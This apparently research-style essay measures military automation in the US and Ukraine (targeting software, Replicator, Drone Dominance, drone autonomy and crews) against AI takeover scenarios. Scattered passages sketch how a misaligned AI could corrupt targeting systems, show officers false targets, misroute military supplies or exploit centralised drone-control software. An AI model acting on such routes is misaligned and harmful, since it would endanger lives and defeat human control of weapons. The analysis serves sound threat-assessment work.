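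Congress could settle whether the directive covers planning software. A House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate committee's version would write the directive's standard of human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

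The Pentagon also has guidelines for responsible AI, but they aren't binding and it doesn't always follow them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but people would rely on that monitoring to find out if an AI had begun to behave differently in the field. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

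AI companies have also set limits. Anthropic's contract ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in 2026 it refused to drop that restriction. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and that replacing it was difficult. Forethought warned against this kind of dependence in its work on coups.

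### Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war. They treat AI as a tool for making predictions, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Decisions also require data, and judgement about how much each possible outcome is worth. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable.

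They conclude that machines can take over a task completely only if the data are good and people already agree on what they want, as in much office work and supply planning. If the data are good but the judgement is difficult, people and machines should work together. If the aims are clear but the data are poor, an army may automate too early and hit the wrong targets. If the data are poor and the judgement is difficult, people have to decide.

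In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds because it has plentiful data, constant repetition and enforceable rules, none of which war reliably provides. He cites as a precedent the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed. Militaries normally make software reliable by repairing it in the field, and Parnas recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter. Programmers would have no time for such repairs in a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

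On the first day of the war in Iran, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children, apparently because of bad data. The school had once been part of a military base, and a preliminary assessment found that American intelligence maps didn't show the change. Klare reports that it is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials blamed human error. But better image recognition wouldn't have helped if the data misidentified a correctly located building.

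Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines drone video, satellite pictures, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send to a chatbot, so a long war can evidently produce a great deal of data. But according to CSIS, Delta began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers and grew one application at a time as soldiers needed them. It took years of work by people close to the fighting, which fits Parnas's point about repair in the field.

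Language models are a harder test of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, which they published before ChatGPT existed. Maven can now help interpret an enemy's intentions and propose responses, which looks a lot like judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that the language model only predicts what a competent officer would suggest, and that officers still decide what the war is for.

That answer is good enough for an army deciding what to delegate, but it is less reassuring about a misaligned AI. Such an AI would have its own goals, so it wouldn't need people to decide what they wanted. It would still need good data, which people could deny it by feeding it false reports or cutting off its sensors. The data half of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is therefore more useful for judging whether a takeover is possible.

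### Scharre's slow road to machine speed

Paul Scharre expects militaries to automate command gradually. On 80,000 Hours, he compared the process to cars, which gained automatic braking and lane keeping before anyone could remove the steering wheel. He thinks automatic control may spread from missile defence to whole fronts over several decades, until machines fight too fast for people to follow. Some Chinese scholars call this point a "battlefield singularity".

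To explain why competition would push people out, Scharre recalled a question from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, about how the United States should respond to an enemy whose machines decide faster but badly. Stock exchanges halt trading when automated sales run out of control, but nobody can call a similar halt to a war. Scharre also thinks human judgement is worth keeping, citing Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of five American missiles was false. Petrov knew the warning system was new and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have questioned the warning in this way. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, wondered whether this was still true of language models, which can draw on a lot of information about what a nuclear war would mean.

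The Iran campaign broadly fits Scharre's forecast, since people kept the final decision while machines did more of the work before it. But that work changed faster than his "several decades" might suggest. Maven went from exercises to a major war in about two years, and CSIS calculates from Palantir's growth figures that Maven may have around 80,000 users. Removing people from the final decision could also be quick, because the software that proposes strikes is already in place.

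### The people behind the fighters

Modern armies have more people in support roles than in combat. The US Army historian John McGrath estimated that combat units made up roughly half of the American force in France in 1918 and about a third in Korea. In Iraq in 2005, the share was under 30% if contractors are included, or roughly two and a half people supporting each fighter. Estimates of the exact share vary, partly because a mechanic in a tank battalion may count as either combat or support.

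If machines replaced every fighter in a force like the one in Iraq and needed as much support as the soldiers did, over 70% of its people would remain. The force would need less food and fewer hospitals, but more spare parts and batteries.

Uncrewed aircraft still need many people on the ground. In 2011, the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, compared with fewer than 100 for an F-16 mission, which is much shorter. Of the 168, roughly 60 launched, landed and maintained the aircraft, about 45 ran the mission remotely, and the remaining 65 or so interpreted the data it collected. Software like Maven's could replace many of the interpreters and perhaps the remote crew. The 60 near the runway would be much harder to replace because they do manual work.

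An FPV drone has a smaller crew, with the work divided the same way. CSIS estimates that it takes three to six people to hit a target with one drone, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack. Software might eventually do all of these jobs except the engineer's.

Taking people off the front does reduce the need for support somewhat, because no military would send as many aircraft and people to recover a drone as to rescue a crew. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

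### Depots, convoys and workshops

Depots are the easiest part of supply to automate, because the floor is flat and the same boxes come through every day. The Pentagon's big warehouses have used conveyors and automated storage for decades. But Amazon, which announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, still employs about 1.5 million people. Its robots bring the shelves to workers, who do much of the picking and packing.

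Armies have shown for some time that machines can deliver supplies. From 2011 to 2014, two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters carried about 2,000 tonnes of cargo for US Marines in Afghanistan, while people on the ground prepared the loads. The US Army has since tested convoys in which driverless trucks follow one driven by a soldier. Yet in October 2026, resupply by uncrewed boats was still among the capabilities the Army's leaders wanted to speed up. Their order, as National Law Review summarises it, also calls for autonomous units in supply and engineering and for more careers in robotics, so the Army expects its machines to need more specialists. Timothy B. Lee saw a similar delay with delivery robots. Ukraine has moved faster with its ground robots, but under much more pressure.

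Repair has changed least. Robots at an Air Force depot in Utah strip paint from F-16s with lasers, but that work is repetitive and the shape is known. Diagnosing a failed engine in a muddy field and replacing the right part is harder to automate because the problem and the conditions vary. Software can predict which parts will fail, but the GAO reported in 2022 that the armed services had made limited progress with this, although Pentagon policy had called for it since the 2000s.

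### Distance from the scenarios

Command is closer than supply to what AI 2027 describes for 2028. In 2026, AI already proposes targets and ranks weapons, and existing policy would allow it to do more. The main technical obstacle is that no American system directs the whole force. Maven was designed for intelligence and targeting, and the Army, Navy and Air Force are each building other command software on top of or beside it. An AI that corrupted one of these systems would not control the others, though the Pentagon is spending heavily to connect them.

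A misaligned AI might not have to wait for that. An AI inside targeting software could show a false target to an officer who has 45 seconds to look at it, much like U3 with its forged order in Clymer's story. The Minab strike shows that a false description can get past human review. But this would be hard to keep up. Within two weeks of the strike, newspapers were reporting that the United States was probably responsible and officials were looking for the cause. An AI could perhaps provoke a crisis with a few such strikes, but not run a campaign against its own side.

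People do nearly all the work of loading, fueling and repairing weapons today, whereas AI 2027 and the Chinese branch of romeo's story imply that robots do it. Even if software took over all the flying and video analysis for the Predator, about a third of its staff would remain, and an AI would have to direct them through earpieces.

An AI could disrupt its opponents' supplies much sooner than it could supply its own army. Computers already track stocks and orders, so an AI without any robots could keep tanks in their barracks by sending fuel or spare parts to the wrong place. By the Lanchester calculation, that could help the AI as much as having far better weapons. Quartermasters with paper records and a telephone could correct the deliveries, but that would take days, and a coup can be over in hours.

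## How many autonomous weapons has the United States fielded?

An AI that captured the Pentagon's targeting software would still need weapons that the software can direct. The Pentagon has spent three years trying to buy these in large numbers, beginning with Replicator. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks launched that program in August 2023 to field several thousand cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025. Replicator is a useful test case because it had a numerical target and a deadline that has now passed.

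The Pentagon called the systems "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them, and "autonomous", though their autonomy was partly an aspiration. Hicks wanted them to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), officials were also thinking of Ukraine, which by some estimates was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. Replicator's two-year goal may have been fewer systems than Ukraine used in one month.

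The systems the Pentagon chose for Replicator include weapons, such as the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, as well as small scouting helicopters, such as Anduril's Ghost-X. A count of Replicator systems therefore overstates the number of weapons.

### Hundreds delivered, thousands on order

The Congressional Research Service cites a former defence official who said that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reports a more favourable account from T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Allen said at the Brookings Institution that his team had supplied hundreds of drones before he left early that summer, and that thousands more were on contract and still being produced.

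These are probably not two independent counts, because the Congressional Research Service also cites a Brookings event about Replicator. In both accounts, the military had received hundreds. They differ in how much credit they give the programme for drones that had not arrived. A defence official described a "successful transition" to the armed services but wouldn't tell DefenseScoop how many systems had been transferred. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, citing operational security, and some members of Congress have complained that they couldn't get information either.

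In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported several causes of the shortfall. Some of the systems were unfinished when officials picked them, and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in the quantities the Pentagon wanted. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many drones from different companies at once. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but other evidence supports its account of the software problem. The Pentagon had hired seven companies to work on it, and one official expected the second batch of purchases to focus on software that lets different systems work together.

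Some people had predicted the delay. Two months after the launch, the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House committee that the Pentagon's purchasing system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" except in very limited circumstances. The programme was also small. The Pentagon asked to redirect $300 million, obtained $200 million for 2024 and requested another $500 million for 2025.

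The software problem matters most for a takeover because software that could command every company's drones would have the weakness Forethought warned about and give an intruder a single target.

### Replicator's successors

The Pentagon announced Replicator's second phase, which focused on defence against small drones, in September 2024. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved it to a new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first purchase in January 2026. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up under Special Operations Command in late 2025, absorbed the rest of Replicator.

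DAWG works on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats, while a separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small FPV drones. Senator Roger Wicker described this split at a hearing, according to the Finnish news report *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran* in Verkkouutiset.

In July 2026, Hegseth reorganised the work again, putting DAWG, the Defense Innovation Unit and the counter-drone task force under a single office for uncrewed systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. That office is now preparing for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth wants running by October 2027. Having so many organisations in three years makes it harder to compare results from year to year. The single office also concentrates orders for American drones in fewer hands, which makes buying easier but goes against Forethought's advice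 to divide control of military AI.

### Drone Dominance

The Drone Dominance programme buys one-way attack drones through competitions called Gauntlets. Soldiers fly the companies' drones on test missions, and the companies with the best scores get orders. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* describes it as a two-year, $1.1 billion programme. It aims to field more than 200,000 drones by 2027 and to cut the price of each from $5,000 to about $3,000.

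Even the number of drones ordered from the first Gauntlet, which ended in March 2026, is unclear. In June, the Department of War said it had ordered 30,000, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the programme's website listed 20,000 at the time. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes the whole gap to the third-placed company, which had no contract yet. That can't be right, because the gap is 10,000 drones and the largest of the first orders was for 3,000.

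By August 25, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones then on order, according to Roblin (2026) in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. The Pentagon had wanted half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half, but after more than five months only three of the eleven companies had finished. The military had also not yet accepted every drone it had received. One company had delivered all 2,000 of its drones, and all were still awaiting inspection.

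Roblin blames a shortage of parts, especially motors, batteries, chips and navigation systems. These parts are scarce because American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese ones that most FPV drones contain. The programme's managers knew about the shortage in advance and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to make the parts. The plan may be slowly working. Neros, a Californian company that finished early, received a bonus order for 2,000 more.

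The drones improved quickly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% managed to fly 10 kilometres. In the second, which ended in September, all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometres. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. With the orders from the first round, the total would be about 82,000, well under half of the goal for 2027.

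The programme tested reusable bomber drones in November, and one American company developed its prototype in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. Designing a small drone evidently takes much less time than building tens of thousands of them without Chinese parts.

### What the 25,000 systems are

In November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East that year, at a cost of about $782 million. Over 24,000 of these are defences against enemy drones (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026). About 1,300, or one in 20, are one-way attack drones, and a little over 100 are uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles.

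The first American squadron of such drones went to the region in December 2025, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The squadron flies LUCAS drones, which are cheap, long-range and modelled on Iran's Shahed, and the United States used them against Iran in March 2026. That is a real change from 2023, but 1,300 is a small number for a war in which American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

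### Money requested and money granted

The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal year 2027, about 237 times the $225.9 million DAWG received for 2026, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The request for the entire Marine Corps was $57.2 billion. The two DAWG figures cover different things, because the 2027 request includes purchases, training and maintenance for uncrewed systems across the department, and DAWG could take up to five years to spend it. The armed services also buy drones themselves, which presumably explains the Pentagon's claim that it invested more than $6 billion in uncrewed systems in a single year.

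Most of the $53.6 billion depends on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion this way in October. By November Congress had not advanced the package, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was "out of time".

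The committees that write the ordinary budget proposed far less for DAWG. The House committee proposed $1 billion (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*), and the Senate committee proposed $3 billion (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). Neither bill is law, and Congress has to agree on one by December 11 or extend its temporary funding.

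Money from Congress can also take a long time to become drones. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. The committee was arguing for its preferred way of funding the military, but Drone Dominance has had a similar delay between order and delivery.

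| What the figure describes | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG, fiscal year 2027 | $53.6 billion | Requested |
| DAWG, fiscal year 2027 | $1 billion (House), $3 billion (Senate) | Proposed in committee bills |
| DAWG, fiscal year 2026 | $225.9 million | Granted |
| Drone Dominance, by 2027 | Over 200,000 drones | Goal |
| Drone Dominance, second Gauntlet | About 60,000 drones | Planned purchase |
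| Drone Dominance, first Gauntlet | 22,320 drones | Ordered by August 25, 2026 |
| Drone Dominance, first Gauntlet | 13,440 drones | Delivered by August 25, 2026; some awaiting inspection |
| Attack drones for the Middle East | Over 1,300 drones | Delivered in 2026 |

### How autonomous are they?

People fly most of the new American drones. In the second Gauntlet, military operators flew 1,858 sorties. The top-scoring drone in the first Gauntlet, the Shrike 10 Fiber, trails a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long that carries the pilot's commands and the video. One version has a second camera to guide it in the final approach. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* explains that the operator can pick a target up to a kilometre away, and the drone then steers itself there even if the enemy jams its link. This version is still semi-autonomous because the operator picks the target.

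The Pentagon describes the drones it wants by 2027 as "AI-enabled", but a drone would qualify with terminal guidance alone. Long-range drones like LUCAS can fly for hours without a pilot, but they usually head for coordinates that a person chose before launch. The counter-drone systems are harder to classify because the Pentagon hasn't said how many are jammers, sensors or interceptors, or how much they do by themselves. Some may work like the Navy's Phalanx gun, which can find and shoot at incoming missiles while sailors watch.

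Nobody outside the government can say how many weapons the United States has that are autonomous in the strict sense. The public evidence suggests that most are defensive systems like Phalanx, and that few if any of the new attack drones choose their own targets. However, there could be secret programmes that this evidence misses, and a software update could let the new drones choose their own targets.

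For a misaligned AI, the need for people nearby may be a bigger obstacle than the pilot's role. Someone has to carry a Shrike to within 20 kilometres of its target, attach the explosive and launch it. The Congressional Research Service lists the number of people needed to operate thousands of drones among the open questions about Replicator. The Shrike is also controlled through a cable, so an AI would have to get into the pilot's control station rather than take over the drone by radio.

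### Compared with a million robots a month

In AI 2027, American and Chinese factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Drone Dominance received about 2,500 drones a month between March and August 2026. To reach a million a month by December 2028, deliveries would have to grow 400-fold, doubling about every three months. If they doubled every eight months, as American fighter production did in the Second World War, that growth would take almost six years.

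Even this comparison overstates how close the United States is to the scenario, because an FPV drone is mainly four motors, a battery, a camera and a radio or cable, while the robots in AI 2027 can build factories. The Pentagon hopes eventually to buy 150,000 drones in each six-month phase, or 25,000 a month, which is still only a fortieth of the scenario's rate.

However, only one programme's deliveries are counted in the 2,500 a month, and American companies also sell drones directly to the armed services and to other customers. Money wouldn't necessarily prevent a much higher rate. A million FPV drones a month at $5,000 each would cost $60 billion a year, not much more than the Pentagon requested for 2027. But companies couldn't fill such an order now, since they were late delivering an order for 22,320.

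The gap is weak evidence against AI 2027. The scenario has no surge in 2026 or 2027, because its robot factories appear only after superintelligence. Replicator's delays came from slow purchasing, immature designs and software that couldn't coordinate different machines. A superintelligence might fix the designs and software quickly, but it would have more trouble with the shortage of motors and batteries, because somebody has to build the plants that make them.

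The American figures are more relevant to an AI that attacks early, as in Clymer's story. By late August 2026, Drone Dominance had delivered 13,440 short-range attack drones, many of them probably still in boxes. An AI that had seized all of them then would have needed people to launch them.

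## How autonomous are Ukraine's drones?

In 2026 Ukraine planned to make about 19,000 drones a day, more than Drone Dominance had delivered to the American military in total by late August. Ukraine is therefore a good test of whether an army with millions of drones is also automated.

### Drones made, ordered and delivered

Ukraine's drone output has roughly doubled every year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives 800,000 for 2023, 2.2 million for 2024 and at least 4 million for 2025, and reports a deputy defence minister's plan to make 7 million in 2026. Savchii and Schönborn put 2023 lower, at 600,000. According to Wall's *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026), the defence ministry confirmed the 2025 figure last April and spoke of more than 7 million for 2026. These totals are rough, because volunteers build drones in home workshops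 and some brigades build their own.

In July 2026, President Zelensky said "We make 10 million drones a year" and that he wants 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). It is unclear whether he meant output or capacity, which is what factories could make if they had enough money and parts. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) calls the figure capacity in one sentence and quotes it as output soon afterwards. Capacity can be much larger than output. In January, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity for FPV drones alone at over 8 million a year, about twice the number of drones of all kinds that Ukraine made in 2025.

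The latest figure, from late November, is one serviceman's claim, not an official count. Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament now in the army, expects Ukraine to produce 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

| Year | Drones of all kinds | FPV drones only |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 600,000 or 800,000 made | – |
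| 2024 | 2.2 million made | About 1.2 million delivered to the army |
| 2025 | Over 4 million made | 3 million expected deliveries |
| 2026 | Over 7 million planned; 10 million a year claimed in July | Capacity of over 8 million; output of 8 to 9 million claimed in November |

The delivery figures in the table come from Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025), whose subheading labels them as production. The defence ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million of the 3 million FPV drones in 2025. In October 2026, the ministry announced that the agency's deliveries were almost 3.7 times as large as in the same period a year earlier. The headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is wrong because the ministry was describing deliveries, not production, and the rise was almost 270%.

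By then the agency had also signed contracts for 54% more FPV drones than in all of 2025, according to UA.NEWS's *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). If its 2025 contracts roughly matched the 2.4 million drones it delivered, the new contracts cover about 3.7 million, less than half of Firsov's figure. Later contracts, purchases by individual units and volunteers' drones could make up part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

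Nearly all of these drones fly short distances. Ukraine makes only about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

### What software does in a strike

A strike usually starts with a reconnaissance drone. These drones find 80–90% of the targets on the front line, according to the KSE Institute. If the drone's crew spots a truck, they pass its position to a strike crew, and a commander decides whether the truck is worth a drone. Someone attaches the explosive to the strike drone and puts it outside the shelter. The pilot launches it and flies it several kilometres using the video from its camera, while the reconnaissance crew tells him where the truck has gone. When he sees the truck, he picks a spot to hit and dives the drone into it.

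Terminal guidance takes over from the pilot in the final dive. The pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on his screen, and a small computer on the drone follows it in the camera's image and steers towards it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. That is a twentieth of a ten-kilometre flight and lasts 18 seconds at 100 km/h. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes the drone, says this AI is very different from the kind that runs in data centres. Simpler modules lose track of a vehicle that drives behind a building and treat it as a new object when it comes out, while better ones recognise it as the same vehicle.

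Target recognition software helps earlier in the process by scanning the video for likely objects, sorting them into categories such as people and vehicles, and tracking them. The Saker Scout drone uses this to find vehicles, even camouflaged ones, and sends their coordinates to a command post. According to the KSE Institute, developers usually surround the AI model with ordinary code that checks its output before anything acts on it.

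Satellite-free navigation gets a drone to the right area when jammers block GPS. The drone can estimate its position from its own movements, or compare the ground below with stored images. This helps long-range drones most, because an FPV pilot with a working video link can see where the drone is.

| Stage | FPV drone without AI | FPV drone with current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Reconnaissance crew | Reconnaissance crew, with software that marks likely targets |
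| Deciding to attack | A person | A person |
| Arming and launching | Crew | Crew |
| Flying to the area | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software that navigates without satellites |
| Choosing the target | Pilot | Pilot |
| Last few hundred metres | Pilot | Software |
| Recording the result | Crew | Crew |

In 2026 the KSE Institute concluded that military AI in Ukraine still mainly kept a human in the loop, and that people often mistake uncrewed weapons for autonomous ones. It said nobody had yet fully developed AI that could fight in unpredictable surroundings with little or no human intervention. Newer reports about FPV drones are mostly consistent with this. In September the defence ministry said that a person still decides whether to use AI guidance, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*.

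The finding fits longer-range drones less well. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* sees AI recognising and choosing targets in almost every video of Ukrainian drones striking Russian supply vehicles far behind the front. Another describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it can lose contact and look for a target itself. If the operator chose only the area, that drone is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The same expert thinks armies will need operators for years, because a drone that makes an error on a 200-kilometre flight might attack its own side or civilians.

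Russia also uses AI-equipped drones, against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, according to Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, but he says their automatic target recognition still makes many errors (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026)). Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Software can already make these decisions crudely, so whether a human makes them depends more and more on Ukraine's rules and the software's error rate.

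### Drones with guidance and how often they hit

There seems to be no public figure for the share of Ukrainian drones that carry AI guidance. Ukrainian forces use more than 70 types of systems that rely on AI or machine vision to hit targets, and more than 200 companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). Dozens of units use the Lupynis.

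The defence ministry said in September that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it didn't publish the starting number. Its monthly totals for all drone hits rose 2.4-fold between January and August, so the share with AI guidance must have grown roughly fourfold. AI guidance could still be rare, because a share of 1% in January would have reached only about 4% by August. A share of 10% would have reached about 42%.

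Price is probably not what limits the use of AI guidance. An ordinary FPV drone costs about $500, or $1,000 with a thermal camera, according to Savchii and Schönborn. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, a $500-class drone with AI terminal guidance that reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 kilometres away. That price sounds low for a drone with such a range, but even a module that doubled the cost of an FPV drone would pay for itself if it doubled the hit rate.

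It is hard to establish whether it does so. Savchii and Schönborn give a hit rate of 20–50% for FPV missions, depending on the operator's experience. The ministry's records suggest a rate near the top of that range. Between March and September 2026 it verified about 1.43 million drone hits, according to monthly totals in UA.NEWS's *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). Drone crews reported just over 3 million strike missions over the same months, according to UA.NEWS's *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). That is a hit rate of 48%, but the true rate was probably lower, because many units had not begun to report their missions in the spring. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. *Game of drones*, from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, estimates that 60–80% of FPV strikes don't destroy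 the target.

The best evidence on guidance is a test that the ministry ran in September with Brave1, the state's defence technology agency. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the companies passed, which required two hits in up to three attempts.

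Six of the seven companies passed the test, which required at least two hits in three attempts. If every drone hits with probability p, the chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³, so this result fits a p of about 0.76, well above the hit rates in combat. But the test was small, and even if p were only 0.5, six or more companies would pass about 6% of the time. The published scenario also includes no mention of jamming or decoys, and no pilots flew the same course by hand for comparison. The test supports the claim that guidance works on a test range, but not that it raises hit rates in combat by any particular amount. Azhnyuk's remark that superior technology "can make you 10,000 times more effective" is a sales claim.

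Terminal guidance should help beginners more than experts, since it handles the part of the flight that takes the most skill. Cotra asked whether the humans an AI needs would have to be experts. Terminal guidance makes it more likely that an AI could rely on a drone crew of non-experts with earpieces.

### Jamming and fibre-optic cables

Jamming is the main reason Ukraine wants drones that can finish an attack alone. An FPV drone needs its radio link until impact, but the link is weakest just before then, when the drone is close to the jammer protecting the target and so low that hills and buildings block the signal. OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75% of all drones that Russia and Ukraine used in 2024. Some jamming comes from the drone's own side. The KSE Institute reports that Ukraine lost up to half of its drones to friendly fire in 2023 and links these losses to badly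 coordinated jammers.

A pilot can change frequency, but the enemy soon jams the new one. When drones began using frequencies of 500 to 600 MHz, new jammers for those bands reached the front within two or three months. If a drone with terminal guidance has locked on to its target before the link fails, jamming can no longer stop it. A jammer would have to break the link before the lock, when the drone is farther away, and that requires more power. After the lock, defenders can only shoot at the drone or try to fool its camera.

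A fibre-optic cable like the Shrike's solves the same problem without AI, because radio jamming doesn't affect it. The pilot can fly the drone behind hills or into a building while staying underground. Fibre-optic drones cost more, need larger batteries, turn less sharply and carry less explosive.

Ukraine had drones controlled through a cable in 2023 but dropped them to concentrate on AI. Russia introduced its own in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped it drive Ukrainian troops out of its Kursk region. Ukraine then returned to them. By late 2025, about 15% of its FPV drones used a cable, compared with 30–50% in some Russian units, according to Euromaidan Press. The KSE Institute's figure for Russian drones overall is also about 15%, so the Russian units that use more of them are probably elite ones.

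Both solutions let a drone get through jamming, but they have opposite effects on autonomy. With a cable, the pilot controls the drone until it explodes, so his side has less reason to let software make decisions. If cables had been cheap and light, armies might have had little reason to automate short-range drones. Because they aren't, armies will have a reason to automate drones for as long as jamming continues, especially at long range, where a cable would be too heavy.

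### The people behind the drones

CSIS estimates that a strike takes three to six people. Ukraine doesn't publish how many drone pilots it has, but crews' mission reports allow a rough estimate. In September 2026, units recorded 1.8 million completed missions, or 60,000 a day, mostly by drones but some by artillery. If each drone crew flew ten missions a day, that would mean about 6,000 crews, or 18,000 to 36,000 people, working each day. If each flew five, the number would double. These figures exclude people on leave or in training.

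From March to September, drone crews reported more reconnaissance missions (nearly 3.6 million) than strikes. They also reported a million deliveries, half a million attempts to intercept other drones and 370,000 flights to lay mines. Automating strikes alone would therefore leave most of the flying to people.

Drones reduce the need for infantry. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that used to need dozens of soldiers in trenches. But getting enough drones is difficult. In 2025 a brigade needed about 2,500 FPV drones a month but used only several hundred.

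Factory workers are even harder to count. Savchii and Schönborn list ten of the largest aerial drone companies, which together employed 3,170 people and earned about $925 million in 2024. The KSE Institute estimates the whole industry's output in 2025 at $6.3 billion, which would imply over 20,000 workers at the same revenue per employee, but that is probably too low. TAF Industries, a large FPV maker, reported $130 million in revenue and only 71 employees, or $1.8 million each, so other people must be doing much of its assembly. Company accounts also leave out the volunteers in home workshops.

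### What share of losses do drones cause?

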